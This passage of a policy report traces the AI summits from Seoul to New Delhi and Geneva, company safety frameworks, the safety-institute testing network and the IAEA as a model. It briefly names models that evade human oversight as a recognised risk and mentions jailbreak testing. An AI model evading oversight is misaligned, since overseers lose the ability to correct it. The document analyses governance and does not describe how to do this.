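At Seoul, the companies promised to set explicit thresholds and said it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave every framework less than 25% for defining how much risk is acceptable, because words like "severe" weren't defined in measurable terms. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6%. Companies did better at writing down who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. In most cases, though, the chief executive makes the final decision, and few companies have anyone independent who can object.

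Some frameworks also became weaker. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but the third version of its framework replaced this with a vaguer phrase about "historical rates". xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach but require them to explain why, so these changes look like minor breaches.

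The institute's grades deserve some caution too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the seven graders are prominent voices of concern about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. Such a penalty may partly explain why Mistral ranked last, but not why it failed to publish the framework it promised in Seoul.

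Signing the commitments says little about a company's grade. Alibaba, which never signed, finished slightly ahead of xAI and Mistral, which did.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Twenty-two days later, it published a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) with only a brief section on safety. According to TIME, details of specific evaluations followed on 28 April and showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

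In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter. The signatories objected to the delay and to Google's refusal to say whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They wanted Google to count any public release as deployment, publish its evaluations on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers.

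Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked the model. It then told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the release. A senior manager had earlier said that the first version was "experimental" and that the report would come with the full launch, but by then Google had already offered the model to all its free users.

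Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording alone. The Seoul text requires companies to report publicly but sets no deadline, and companies are meant to explain how outsiders are involved but don't have to name them. But a safety report is most useful before millions of people have the model. Giving government testers access only after release also falls short of the testing before and after release that Britain had announced at Bletchley.

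Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. xAI had still published no report on Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after releasing it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) adds that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Since the commitments apply only to frontier models, and the companies decide which of their models count, a company can easily avoid them by saying that a model is not a frontier model.

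### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that contains no such unilateral commitment.

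Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on disclosure. The company sets out a safety roadmap, publishes risk reports and provides for outside experts to review them. It also recommends measures for the whole industry and keeps separate commitments that relate to competitors. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

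This argument has some merit. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful developers. But any signatory could make this argument, so it is an argument against the fourth Seoul commitment as a whole. The companies already knew they had competitors when they promised in May 2024 to stop.

Anthropic did at least explain itself at length, as the Seoul text requires. The previous version of its policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks against what other companies' models can do. Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline for everyone who measures against it.

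By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers thought that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. Voluntary promises cannot provide a pause of that kind, which would need government involvement and probably some way of inspecting data centres.

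### Would the companies have done it anyway?

There is no clean way to tell whether the Seoul summit led companies to publish their frameworks, because nobody can observe the same companies without the summit, but the publication dates help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the summit opened, so Seoul cannot have caused those. Several of the other nine of the 12 frameworks came out in the days around the Paris summit, when the commitment fell due, which would be an odd coincidence if the companies had been planning to publish regardless. The deadline therefore probably mattered, at least for companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 that had no framework in May 2024.

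Whether it changed what they did with their models is much more doubtful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined how well 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. The companies with high scores tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Signing early may have made companies more careful, but a simpler explanation is that the companies that already took safety seriously were the first to sign.

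The record after Bletchley also gives little reason for confidence. Four major developers agreed there to give access to their models for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access.

Companies have sometimes held back without a pledge that required it. In the first half of 2026, after dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It released a successor with safeguards to the public only in June. The model's obvious danger seems to have been reason enough, perhaps along with the legal and commercial consequences of a disaster.

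The Seoul summit probably led between five and nine companies to write a safety policy earlier than they otherwise would have, but there is little evidence that it stopped or delayed a model. The pledge to write a framework was easier to keep than the pledge to hold back a dangerous model, because writing a framework takes a few people a few months, whereas a company that doesn't release a finished model could lose its place in the market.

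The summit's larger effect may have been on legislation. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own framework. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. GovAI traces both laws, and New York's RAISE Act, partly to the companies' voluntary frameworks. The Seoul summit spread a practice that legislators could then copy, but METR had proposed the idea and Anthropic had adopted it in 2023. California might well have acted without a summit. It is also hard to justify a fine for breaking a framework that the company wrote vaguely to keep its options open.

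### The network of safety institutes

The governments that signed the leaders' declaration also agreed to a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. They wanted their institutes to share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together, and they expressed a "shared ambition" to form an international network. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only developing country and the only member that had not signed the statement of intent.

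Joint testing helps safety institutes work out why their results differ. If the British and Japanese institutes get different results for the same model, the model may behave differently in Japanese, or the institutes may have tested it differently. Small choices, such as how to word a question or how many attempts to allow, can change a score.

For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. They mainly wanted to learn how to make such tests comparable.

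Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. People and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a country without fluent human graders could easily overestimate how safe a model is for its people.

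In a third exercise in 2025, the institutes moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The institutes focused on methodological problems, because testing a system that takes dozens of steps is much harder than grading a single answer.

The tests are scientifically useful, and Kenya's part in them is more substantial than attending a ministerial session. But they give the members no power over companies. The multilingual exercise used open-weight models, so it needed no developer's permission. To test a closed model, the institutes still rely on whatever access its developer grants. The network also covers few countries, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that government safety and security institutes have spread to more countries.

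In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The new name accurately describes the joint tests and is probably easier for the American government to support.

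## The Paris and New Delhi summits: from safety to access and growth

Governments removed the word "safety" from the summits' names before they removed it from the institutes' names. France called the third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and India called the fourth, in New Delhi a year later, the AI Impact Summit. The number of countries supporting the main declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, but governments dropped nearly everything they had written about catastrophic risk.

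### Why France chose "action"

As Clifford understood it, France agreed in 2023 to host an AI safety summit. By the time it held the summit, it had other priorities. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, describes a French push to frame AI policy around opportunities as well as risks.

The shift was partly industrial policy. France is home to Mistral, one of the few European companies that train large models, and just before the summit President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. Martin Tisné, Macron's envoy for public-interest AI, also made a wider argument, telling Kahn that countries other than the United States and China were "more in the same boat" than they thought. A summit about access gave these countries a reason to come, whereas at Bletchley most of them could only discuss the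 dangers of models they did not build.

India co-hosted the Paris summit, and a French and an Indian official led its working group on governance. The group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group deliberately took a broad view, from technical standards and ethics guidelines to safety frameworks. In 2023, Britain had instead kept the agenda narrow to avoid duplicating other bodies' work.

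### The statement on inclusive and sustainable AI

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China signed it, having stayed out of the Seoul texts. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
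- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for jobs and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Three projects accompany these priorities. The first is a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which would support shared data, models, compute and training. The second is an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency. The third is a network of observatories on AI and work. The signatories noted that no earlier summit had discussed energy. They also backed the United Nations' planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

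The Paris statement addresses safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity (roughly, the reliability of what people read and see), the only specific risk in the paragraph. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit, but the statement contains none. The signatories also do not mention the International AI Safety Report, although its first full edition had come out two weeks before.

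The statement is not legally binding. In the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 4 February, officials asked the member states' ambassadors to approve it on that basis. The text was therefore largely settled almost a week before the summit opened, so the refusals to sign probably did not come from a last-minute dispute over wording.

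### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

Vice President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to the American refusal. He told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, then said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (quoted in Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treats the speech as a sign of a three-way rift. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Washington wanted a hands-off approach, Europe was tightening its rules and China was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

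In his speech, transcribed in The Spectator's *Read*, Vance argued that conferences of this kind tended to be too cautious and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He objected to European rules on privacy and online content, whose costs fall hardest on small firms. When a large established company asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should consider whether it would protect the public or the company. He also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, clearly meaning China, and offered American AI as the alternative.

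The point about established companies is a good one, and critics of Bletchley from the opposite political side had worried about the same companies. But it concerns who should write the rules and whom they should cover, so it does little to answer the Bletchley governments' worries about misuse and loss of control. Vance accepted that some safety concerns were still valid, but said that governments should concentrate on the opportunity.

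An administration with these views was unlikely to sign the statement, which ties AI governance to the United Nations and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The statement also mentions gender equality, the environment and market concentration, and the Trump administration was hostile to international commitments on most of these.

Britain gave a different reason. A government spokesperson said the text was not clear enough in practice about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. In effect, Britain was complaining that the statement was too weak on the subjects it had raised at Bletchley. Three days after the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits this explanation reasonably well. But Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration a year later does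 not fit, because the declaration is less specific than the Paris statement about governance and hardly more specific about national security. A simpler explanation is that Britain did not want to diverge from the United States, which also refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi, though the British government never said so.

### Current AI, the public-interest fund

The most tangible result of the Paris summit was a non-profit called Current AI. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* treats it as the public-interest platform mentioned in the statement, while The Innovator says nine governments, including India, announced that platform separately. The two have such similar purposes and members that the difference probably matters little.

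Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) puts the initial investment at $400 million and lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. France contributed €100 million, roughly a quarter of the initial investment. Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland joined as country partners, offering political support but not necessarily money. The partnership aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

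Current AI plans to make grants in three areas:

- **Data:** opening up useful local data sets, for instance in health care, education and the media
- **Openness:** paying for open-source tools and common standards
- **Accountability:** supporting audits of models and data, and public involvement in decisions about AI

Tisné, who founded it, told Kahn that the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data, not compute. Governments hold health records and other data that are not on the internet, and they could release some of this data in forms that protect privacy. He also favoured small models built for one job, because they use less energy and are easier to check for bias.

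This is plausible for a model that identifies crop diseases, for example, but much less plausible for general-purpose models. Macron promised that Current AI would give its partners computing power as well as data, but Clifford forecast that a single frontier model of 2024 would cost at least $600 million, more than the whole fund. Current AI can improve what people build on open models, but on this budget it cannot offer an alternative to the frontier companies.

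Current AI has been slow to spend its money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that it made its first grants in July 2026, 17 months after the launch. They gave $3.2 million to four organisations, under 1% of the initial sum. Commitments stood at a little over $400 million, so the fund had made almost no visible progress towards $2.5 billion. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, formerly head of AI strategy at Mozilla, wants a "public option" that is free to everyone, as the World Wide Web is. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and cannot get a useful answer in her own language. Stanciuc also describes two early products, a device called Suno Sutra and a chat service called Alpha Chat.

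The fund has also tried to find out what is missing, and at the start of July 2026 it released the first version of its Open Source AI Gap Map. The map covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 data sets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). Another 24,400 items have not yet been sorted. The low number of data sets gives some support to Tisné's claim about the bottleneck, although the map's compilers chose which products to cover first. A funder can reasonably spend its first year on a survey like this, but a country that joined in February 2025 hoping for data or compute had received very little by summer 2026.

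### The complaint that Paris sidelined safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity on the day it ended. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems might together match the abilities of a country of exceptionally intelligent people, and he wanted governments to give more time to security risks and the effect on jobs. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since he also argued that democracies should keep their lead over China, and his company would benefit from policies to that end. Still, his complaint about the pace was fair, because in February 2025 governments knew little more about what the next models would be able to do than they had at Bletchley.

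The hosts' reply, found mostly in the documents, is that safety was still on the agenda as one subject among several. On this view, it shared the agenda with work, energy and access because people in most countries care more about those. Singh and Verdier could point to the safety frameworks in their working group's survey, and the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists trust in AI as one of the summit's five themes, along with public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

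That reply answers the charge that Paris ignored safety, but Amodei's criticism was that the summit had added nothing on safety, and he was right about the summit's statement. The French government could have kept its broad agenda and still held a session on the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The summit was also the companies' own deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and that deadline was probably its main contribution to frontier safety.

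### New Delhi and the seven pillars

India held the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country and by far the largest. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

Published counts of the declaration's endorsers vary. The official release that The Pioneer quotes gives 88 countries and international organisations, which means 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances small farmers. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) gives the same total on 21 February but counts all 88 as countries. More governments joined later, and by 31 May the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 90 countries and the same two organisations.

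The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian government called chakras. Each one comes with at least one voluntary product:

| Pillar | What the governments want | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to the basic resources for AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide use of applications that already work | Global AI Impact Commons |
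| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note |
| Science | More research infrastructure, shared across borders | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI that reaches every part of society | A platform for exchanging practices |
| Human capital | Training for workers, officials and the public | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook |
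| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy and costs less | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

The declaration is not binding, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in its short text. The governments only "take note" of most of the products, a phrase that the UN General Assembly defines as implying neither approval nor disapproval. A government that endorsed the declaration has therefore not promised to join the science network or follow the reskilling principles and, strictly speaking, has not even approved of them. The declaration has no budget, target, deadline or arrangement for reporting on progress.

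### The Charter and the two Commons

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the most ambitious of these products. It is a framework for widening access to AI resources, which NDTV lists as foundation models (large models that others can adapt), data sets and compute, and for supporting innovation that suits local needs. No endorsing government offered compute, models or money for it in the declaration, so anything that starts under the Charter will depend on separate decisions by the governments and companies that own these resources.

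The **Global AI Impact Commons** is meant to help countries copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere. If one country has a good AI tool for reading chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist, health officials in other countries should be able to find it, learn how it performed and adapt it. This is cheap and does not require anyone to give up an advantage, so it is probably the most likely of the three to be useful soon. The declaration describes the Commons in the present tense, as a platform that "provides" a way to repeat successful uses, which suggests that some version of it existed in February 2026. The declaration does not set up a way to measure how many countries have reused anything from it.

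The **Trusted AI Commons** is a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practices for making AI secure and reliable, which any country can adapt. It is the declaration's closest item to safety work, but the governments recognised only its "development", so it was apparently unfinished. A regulator in a country without a safety institute could use shared prompts and methods to repeat Singapore's multilingual exercise on an open-weight model in a local language. But the Commons does not give anyone access to closed models before release, which the Bletchley arrangement was meant to provide.

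CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the governments combined this cooperation with respect for national sovereignty. In practice, each government will decide for itself whether to use any of the three. The declaration does not take up the idea of an international agency, although Altman again called for something like an IAEA for AI at the summit.

### Why the United States and China both endorsed it

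The United States and China both backed the Bletchley declaration, but China did not sign the main declaration in Seoul and the United States did not sign the one in Paris. NDTV credits the New Delhi text with bridging the priorities of advanced AI economies and of developing countries that want access to the technology, which it did largely by leaving things out.

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", the two adjectives in the title of the Paris statement, or the terms "human rights", "gender", "governance" and "United Nations". India's programme for the summit had pillars called "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", which became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment" in the declaration. Neither government has published its reasons for endorsing, but those two changes are hard to explain except as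 concessions to Washington.

What remained suited the United States quite well. The governments recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and want policies that enable innovation, which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. Spreading AI around the world is also profitable for the American companies that sell most of it.

China had its own reasons. It had already made access for developing countries its theme by leading the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity building and proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. The references to national sovereignty match its usual position, and the passage supporting open-source applications helps Chinese developers of open-weight models.

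Both countries could also endorse the declaration without giving anything up. Its endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel, and a text acceptable to all of them was unlikely to settle anything they disagree about.

### The declarations side by side

| Text | Countries | US and China | Risk | Testing | Access for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Both | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Developers should test frontier models | Support for capacity building, no money |
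| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | US only | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Governments to work on risk thresholds | Capacity building and joint research, no budget |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | China only | Information integrity | Nothing on frontier models; support for audits | First priority, with a public-interest platform |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Both | "Security aspects", unspecified | Shared tools and benchmarks | Main subject, with a voluntary charter |

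The column on risk changed most. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul described how a frontier model might cause a disaster. In Paris they named one much milder danger, and in New Delhi they named none. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Evidence of danger was growing over the same period. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit, but the governments did not mention it.

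The passages on access grew longer without becoming much firmer. The Bletchley signatories welcomed help for developing countries, and most of the New Delhi declaration is about such help, but it commits no more money than the Bletchley text did. Paris did best on this count because it produced a fund. Overall, the summits replaced fairly specific language about safety with fairly vague language about access, which is not the same as trading safety for access.

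### Lost purpose or wider membership

One reading is that the series lost its purpose, which was to address frontier risk in a small, focused meeting. By New Delhi, the summit had become very large and covered nearly every subject, and no government had to discuss what it would do if a company built a dangerous model. Many other bodies already worked on digital skills and development, but no intergovernmental meeting had been devoted to frontier risk before Bletchley.

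The other reading is that the summit series gained countries that Bletchley left out. Sixty-four of the 90 countries on the New Delhi list had not been at Bletchley. Twelve countries from Africa and 13 from Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the declaration, compared with three and two at Bletchley. The African countries include Ethiopia, Gambia and Mozambique, which are among the world's poorest. If a frontier model causes a catastrophe, these countries will suffer from it too, and they are more likely to support safety rules if they have something to gain from the process.

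Membership grew, but by less than it appears. Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, is not on the New Delhi list, and neither are South Africa and the African Union Commission, which signed in Paris. More importantly, endorsing a declaration that imposes no duties does not give a country any influence over how companies build or test AI. Kenya probably gains more from the network of safety institutes, where its experts help to run tests, than from signing in New Delhi.

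Safety work continued after the summits turned to other things. Companies kept publishing frameworks, the institutes kept running joint tests, and Bengio's team kept producing the scientific report, none of which needed a new declaration each year. A narrower summit would not necessarily have done better. After January 2025 the American government did not want an international agreement on AI safety, so a Paris summit modelled on Bletchley might have failed.

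On balance, the first reading is closer to the truth. Wider membership and frontier safety are compatible, and the Paris and New Delhi hosts could have asked a large group of countries to discuss both. The United States, China and most of the developing world's larger economies were at New Delhi. They could at least have repeated the sentence about catastrophic harm that 28 governments had accepted in 2023, since 26 of those governments were on the New Delhi list. They may not have tried, or they may have tried and the United States refused. Either way, the summits no longer gave governments a regular occasion to deal with the problem that had led Britain to start them.

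### Geneva in June 2027

Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Switzerland will host the next summit in the series, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

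The word "safe" has therefore returned, but it describes the use of AI. A hospital can use a diagnostic tool safely even if no one has checked whether the latest frontier model helps people make weapons. The Swiss government says it has kept the framework open to allow for new developments, so frontier risk could still be included, but the published agenda does not guarantee it.

Access will stay on the agenda. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said in July 2026 that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries, among other questions (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). He also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider has a more modest plan, which is to help communities with few resources find their way around the many existing forums (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).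 That would help a small ministry that cannot send staff to all of them.

The Geneva summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the yearly meeting where ITU and other UN agencies show practical applications of AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Rösti wants stable processes for international dialogue. The series has lacked these because each host so far has chosen its own subject.

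Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the European laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. The government will accept sponsors, but their money must not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Before the summit, Switzerland will hold a series of consultations with governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

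## The International Atomic Energy Agency: inspection combined with development aid

The summit declarations dealt with safety and access in separate passages, and no government had to accept a safety rule to get help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, combines the two by carrying out inspections and helping poorer countries treat cancer and control crop pests. Scholars disagree about whether its aid and inspections support each other or whether the aid makes nuclear weapons more likely.

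### Eisenhower's uranium bank and the two aims of the Statute

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations General Assembly. He expected other countries, possibly all of them, to eventually learn how to build nuclear weapons. He wanted the nuclear powers to hand over some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to the agency, which would be linked to the United Nations. The agency would guard this material and allocate it to farming, medicine and especially electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world".

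Each transfer would shrink a military stockpile and supply a peaceful project. Eisenhower also thought a great virtue of the plan was that governments could start without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection. The proposal was therefore partly a way to avoid the issue of inspection, which is now the agency's best-known work.

Eighty-two states took part in the conference that settled the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty. Article II sets out the agency's two aims in one sentence each. The agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

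The second aim covers only help that the agency provides, requests or supervises, though states can ask the agency to check other activities too. A member that built a bomb entirely with its own materials, outside any such arrangement, would not have misused the agency's help.

The agency's Statute ties help closely to inspection. A country that wants a research reactor, for instance, sends the agency a description of the project. The Board of Governors, a committee of member states, considers whether the project is feasible and safe, whether the country could pay for it in some other way, and what the world's "under-developed areas" need. If the Board approves, the country signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting inspection. If the country breaks the agreement and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop the help and take back its materials.

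This is a form of conditional access, in which a country gets the technology if it accepts the safety rules. But the less valuable the help is, the weaker the threat to withdraw it. The uranium bank never became important, because countries mostly bought reactors and fuel directly from the governments and companies that made them. The agency therefore had much less to withhold than Eisenhower had imagined.

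### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended inspection from individual projects to whole countries. The treaty (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) divides its members into two groups. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept the agency's safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, even if it receives no aid.

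In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help others should do so, taking into account the needs of developing areas. Under Article VI, all members also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

This bargain sets firmer obligations on inspection than on aid or disarmament. A non-nuclear state that joined after the treaty's first months had to start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the day it joined and bring it into force within 18 months. The treaty has no comparable deadline for aid or disarmament, sets no amount of aid and does not oblige any particular supplier to sell. It also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, though all five have voluntarily opened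 some civilian sites to the agency.

Article IV also leaves a serious technical problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors and for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer around 90%. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes how a government can cite its treaty right to justify buying technology that would bring it close to a bomb. The treaty also lets any member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

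### How safeguards work

Safeguards have two jobs, according to Stern and Pepper (2013), in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program*. Inspectors have to detect the removal of material from known sites, and they have to provide assurance that a country has no secret ones. The process runs as follows:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every site that will hold it. Under the current rules it must do this as soon as it decides to build.
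2. The operator of each site keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains, much as a bank does with cash.
3. Inspectors compare these accounts with the site's operating records. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna.
4. Between visits, cameras record activity in important rooms, and seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them.
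5. If the state has accepted the Additional Protocol, it also declares uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and relevant research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours.
6. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
7. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.
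8. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or take other measures.

The agency added the fifth step because of Iraq, where inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the work had taken place close to buildings they had been visiting for years. They had checked what Iraq declared, and most of that was in order. The Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states now have one in force. It is still voluntary, so a government with something to hide can refuse it or stop applying it.

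Environmental sampling has also made secret nuclear work harder to hide. An inspector wipes a cloth over a wall or a machine, and a laboratory analyses the particles it picks up, which can be too small to see. Centrifuges leave traces of the uranium that has passed through them, and these traces reveal how enriched it was. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult.

Steps 7 and 8 have different voting rules. The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It can therefore find a country in breach over the objections of Russia or the United States, but either can then veto action in the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are to stop assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the country's membership privileges. These may do little to deter a country that no longer needs the agency's help.

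### A worked example with 8 kilograms of plutonium

The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

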